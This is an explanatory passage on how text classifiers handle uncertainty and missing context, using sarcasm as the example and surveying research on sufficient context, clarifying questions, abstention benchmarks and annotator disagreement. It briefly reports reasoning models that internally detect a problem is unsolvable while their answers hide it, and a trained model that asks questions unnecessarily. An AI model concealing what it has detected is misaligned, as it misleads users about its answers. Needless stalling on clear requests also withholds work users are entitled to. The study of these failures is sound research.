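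For "Great.", one clarification might be that the author backed the loser, and another that the author backed the winner. With the proportions used earlier, the averaged answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the answers under each clarification have an average entropy of 0.38 bits. The difference of 0.50 bits comes from not knowing the author's side. If the model were unsure because of an unfamiliar slang word instead, both clarifications would leave it about as unsure as before, and the difference would be close to zero.

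The remaining 0.38 bits could come from ignorance or real ambiguity. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) therefore also compares several models, sampling ten answers from each model for each of five clarifications of a question. If the models differ on the same clarified input, at least some of them lack knowledge. If they all give the same label 60%, the input is more likely to be ambiguous, although models trained on similar text can lack the same knowledge.

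These methods can test only for gaps that the clarifications cover. For "The trains are running beautifully today", they will miss the gap unless one clarification mentions a strike. The clarifications also don't establish which situation is real, so they can show what information to look for but cannot replace it.

### Confident because of a shortcut

A confidence threshold catches only low-confidence errors, but shortcuts produce errors with high confidence. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how this happens in training. If an irrelevant cue predicts the label for most examples, a classifier can use it to fit them correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then becomes so small that training hardly pushes the classifier to learn better cues. It tends to memorise the exceptions instead, which does not help it classify new ones.

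*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) measures how abstention affects accuracy within groups of examples that share a label and an irrelevant cue. In an invented example, a classifier treats exclamation marks as a sign of sarcasm and is given 100 sarcastic posts without any. It calls 80 of them sincere with 95% confidence and correctly labels the other 20 with 60% confidence, so its accuracy on these posts is 20%. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, it answers only the 80 it had wrong, and its accuracy on the posts it answers falls to zero. Its average accuracy across every kind of post it answers may still rise, because the cue matches the label in most other posts.

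This would affect text such as the unmarked sarcasm that people write for their friends. Calibrating the classifier's scores on data from the same source would not reveal the problem, since the shortcut works on that data too.

### Sufficient context

Another approach is to check whether the input settles the answer, instead of how confident the model is. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Sufficient Context* for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They define a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If the context supports several answers, it is sufficient only if it also contains enough information to choose between them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because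 there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

Context can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room that the "404" web error is named after. A page explaining what the error means is highly relevant but doesn't answer the question, while a page that names CERN does. The CERN story is apparently a legend, but the definition of sufficiency requires only that the context support an answer, not that the answer be true.

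Joren and colleagues tested whether a language model can apply the definition of sufficient context. People labelled 115 question-context pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. The people judged the context insufficient in 52 of the pairs (45.2%). The table shows how often each of five models abstained, answered wrongly or answered correctly on those 52 pairs.

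| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 19 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 21 | 5 |

When the context did not settle the question, the models still answered between 27% and 50% of the time, and most of those answers were wrong for every model except GPT-4o. The sample is small and the models date from 2024, but Joren and colleagues found a similar pattern on three larger question sets.

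Supplying documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when it had no documents and on 52% when it had them. Part of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer.

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases on the larger datasets. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and for others it already had the answer stored. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence to predict errors. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the combination was more accurate than confidence alone, by more than 10 points in the best case. It made no difference on one dataset where Gemma 2 was right only 18.4% of the time.

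In one experiment, training a model to say "I don't know" worked badly. Researchers took 2,000 training questions, found 400 that had insufficient context, and changed the answers to those 400 to "I don't know". They then trained a small Mistral model on the full set. On one set of questions, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on ordinary answers seems to have made it more likely to answer, which outweighed the effect of the 400 "I don't know" examples.

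### From questions to labels

The definition applies to text classification if we treat "Is this text sarcastic?" as the question and the whole input as the context. "Great." has insufficient context because both labels are plausible and nothing in the text favors either one. The reply about the rigged system has insufficient context for the same reason.

Joren and colleagues' test needs two changes before it can be used for classification. They count a context as insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge that the context does not provide. Applied strictly, this would exclude much of the sarcasm that a well-informed reader understands, so a rater for classification should ask whether the text and general knowledge together settle the label. A yes-or-no judgement is also too coarse. Knowing that the writer of "Great." backed the loser makes sarcasm 80% likely rather than 30%,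 but the label is still uncertain. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded score as future work.

Insufficient context is also harder to notice in classification, because a guess between two labels is often right, while an invented birthplace is almost always wrong. For example, "not sarcastic" is the correct label for 70% of the "Great." posts. Good accuracy can therefore hide how often a classifier is guessing.

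Language models rarely abstain from classification on their own. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) had four open models judge whether 3,263 German tweets broke German laws against insult and defamation. Fewer than 1% of the outputs lacked a usable label, yet the best system missed 26% of the illegal tweets, and more than half of those it flagged were legal. The models were instructed to answer true or false, which partly explains why they so rarely abstained. A designer who wants a model to abstain has to offer that option.

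### When is a question worth asking?

A system can search for the missing fact instead of giving up. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system in which one component compares the retrieved text with the request, identifies what is missing, and triggers another search. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the next one looks for "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly when it also had to choose among four document collections. The component can detect that a fact is missing even if every word is familiar, unlike a model that lists the words it does not recognise.

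Searching takes time, and asking a person takes that person's attention. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from decision theory to decide whether a question is worth it. Let V be the expected value of the best action given what the system has so far. For a question q with possible answers y:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

The system asks question q only if its value of information, VoI(q), exceeds the cost of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison to choose between asking and acting immediately.

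Suppose a correct label for "Great." is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without asking a question, V is 0.70. With the proportions used earlier, the expected value of V after asking which side the author backed is 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.91. Asking cuts the errors from 30 to 9 per 100 posts, so it is worthwhile if one query is less bad than 0.21 of an error.

A second question would help less, preventing at most 0.20 errors per author who backed the loser and 0.03 per author who backed the winner, so a system might ask it only of those who backed the loser. Asking authors directly whether they were being sarcastic would prevent 0.30 errors per author if they answered honestly.

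The value of a question also depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly finding sarcasm counts as a loss of 1 and missing it as a loss of 5, the best label for "Great." without more information is "sarcastic", with an average loss of 0.70 per post. Knowing the author's side lowers the average loss to 0.17, so asking about it is worth 0.53. In the original example, asking whether the author used a phone or a computer is worth nothing, because the answer never changes the label.

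A fixed confidence threshold ignores all this. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which a correct animal is worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. A system that stops asking at 90% confidence treats both alike, although the same gain in confidence is worth ten times as much for the diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. Across four tasks and several penalties, it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's choices similarly, as a balance between the expected regret of acting too soon and the penalty for asking a question.

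The election example gives the probabilities, but a real system has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues use the language model for this. If a shortcut has made the model 95% sure of the wrong label, it will estimate that asking is worth almost nothing.

### Do models ask?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models often answer when they should ask, though the results vary a great deal. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, including questions with missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), reasoning models asked for a missing premise only about half the time, even when the prompt told them they could. When they did ask, they usually asked for the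 right thing.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed or blurred important details in 400 questions from tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A second language model played the user and revealed only what the tested model asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every missing detail in 12.4% of the conversations that reached a final answer, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.8%. Gemini was still right on 56.7% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 49.5%, so some of the missing details were unnecessary or easy to guess. With all the details, Gemini was right about 93% of the time on the four original tests.

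The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for asking about missing details and penalties for answering too early. The share of conversations in which it obtained every detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Some of the accuracy gain may not come from asking, because its score on complete medical questions also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%. It also became more likely to ask when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it answered only 62.5% of clear requests directly, compared with 100% before, though judging from the published percentages, this test appears to have had only eight clear requests.

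Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared people with reasoning models on school mathematics problems with one quantity removed and on other unanswerable questions. They told the models that information might be missing. The 83 people whose answers they analysed recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the models, and took no longer over them than over answerable ones. The models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. Penalising reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models had detected that a problem was unsolvable, even though their answers did not indicate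 this.

Newer models do better in some settings. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) withheld half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. GPT-5.5 still answered confidently in 14% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. But GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, and the paper reports that the ranking changed with other judges. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long software tasks. Letting models ask the user questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%.

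*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models notice stated contradictions far more often than missing information. This is a problem for sarcasm detection, because the text usually gives no sign that a fact is missing. These tests also assume that a user is available to answer questions. A program that labels millions of old posts can rarely ask the people who wrote them, so it has to query an archive or a search engine.

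### Predicting how people will disagree

If no single label is right, a classifier can predict how people's judgements will be distributed. In one experiment, a participant imagined a friend saying "hi!" and replied "hi". Four observers rated the sarcasm of this reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. A single label would hide that one of them suspected sarcasm.

The Learning with Disagreements competitions test such predictions. The second, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used only subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language, for which its organisers considered training on a single combined label obviously inappropriate. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which included the 7,036 everyday replies that Jang and Frassinelli collected and 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages that readers had marked as ironic or not.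 Teams predicted both the distribution of judgements for each text and each annotator's judgement, and lower scores were better.

| | Sarcasm ratings: distribution | Irony: distribution | Sarcasm ratings: individuals | Irony: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.746 | 0.422 | 0.156 | 0.289 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 1.170 | 0.518 | 0.239 | 0.316 |
| Random answers | 1.543 | 0.687 | 0.352 | 0.499 |

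The first column shows how many points, on average, the predicted ratings would have to shift to match the real ones. The second adds up the errors for "ironic" and "not ironic", so it is twice the error in the predicted share of readers who saw irony. That error was about 21 percentage points for the best system and 26 for the simple baseline.

Even perfect predictions would not score zero, so the gain is larger than it looks. If each of five readers has a 30% chance of finding a reply ironic, the share who do will differ from 30% by about 17 points on average. For irony, predicting individual readers' answers was harder still. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and no other system did significantly better than always giving the most frequent answer.

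The winning team added the annotator's earlier judgements to the model's input, which improved its predictions far more than adding the annotator's age or gender did. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show how well this would work for annotators the model was not trained on.

Predicting the distribution of readers' judgements works better for perceived sarcasm than for intended sarcasm, because readers can agree with each other and still be wrong about what the author meant. Most readers misjudged the sincere post "Good for her". If every reader took "Great." as sincere, a perfect prediction of their judgements would not reveal the 30 authors who meant it sarcastically.

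### Does abstaining just pass the problem to people?

Most systems that abstain send the text to a person, who may have no more information than the classifier. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes moderators whose software may not show everything relevant and whose employers measure their speed, so spending longer on an unclear post can count against them. One person it quotes says "there's so much missing context" even with a solid policy. Another finds it hard to tell friendly banter from real harm and says coded language can change faster than people can detect it.

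In the election example, a reviewer who sees only "Great." can do no better than the classifier's 30 errors per 100 posts, so abstaining adds the cost of the reviewer without reducing errors. If the reviewer can also find out which candidate the author backed, the errors fall to 9 per 100, and each review prevents an average of 0.21 errors, the same as a query. The classifier should hand over a text only if the person's chance of error is lower than its own by more than the cost of the review.

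The volume is also a problem. A site that receives a million comments a day might get 53,000 that depend on context, and reviewing those at two minutes each would take about 220 people working eight-hour days.

These are good reasons not to treat human review as a remedy on its own, but they apply less to a system that also reports what information is missing. Readers in Wallace and colleagues' study often asked for context. If a classifier similarly output "the label depends on the previous comment", a moderator would know where to look.

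Some uses don't need a label for each text. A researcher who wants to know how many of the 100 posts are sarcastic can add up the probabilities. If the classifier gives each post a 30% chance of being sarcastic, the estimate is 30, which is correct, whereas labelling every post "not sarcastic" gives zero. This works only if the 30% holds for the posts being counted. A moderator deciding whether to remove a particular post can't average this way, and if nobody can find the missing context, the platform has to choose in advance which mistake it would rather make.
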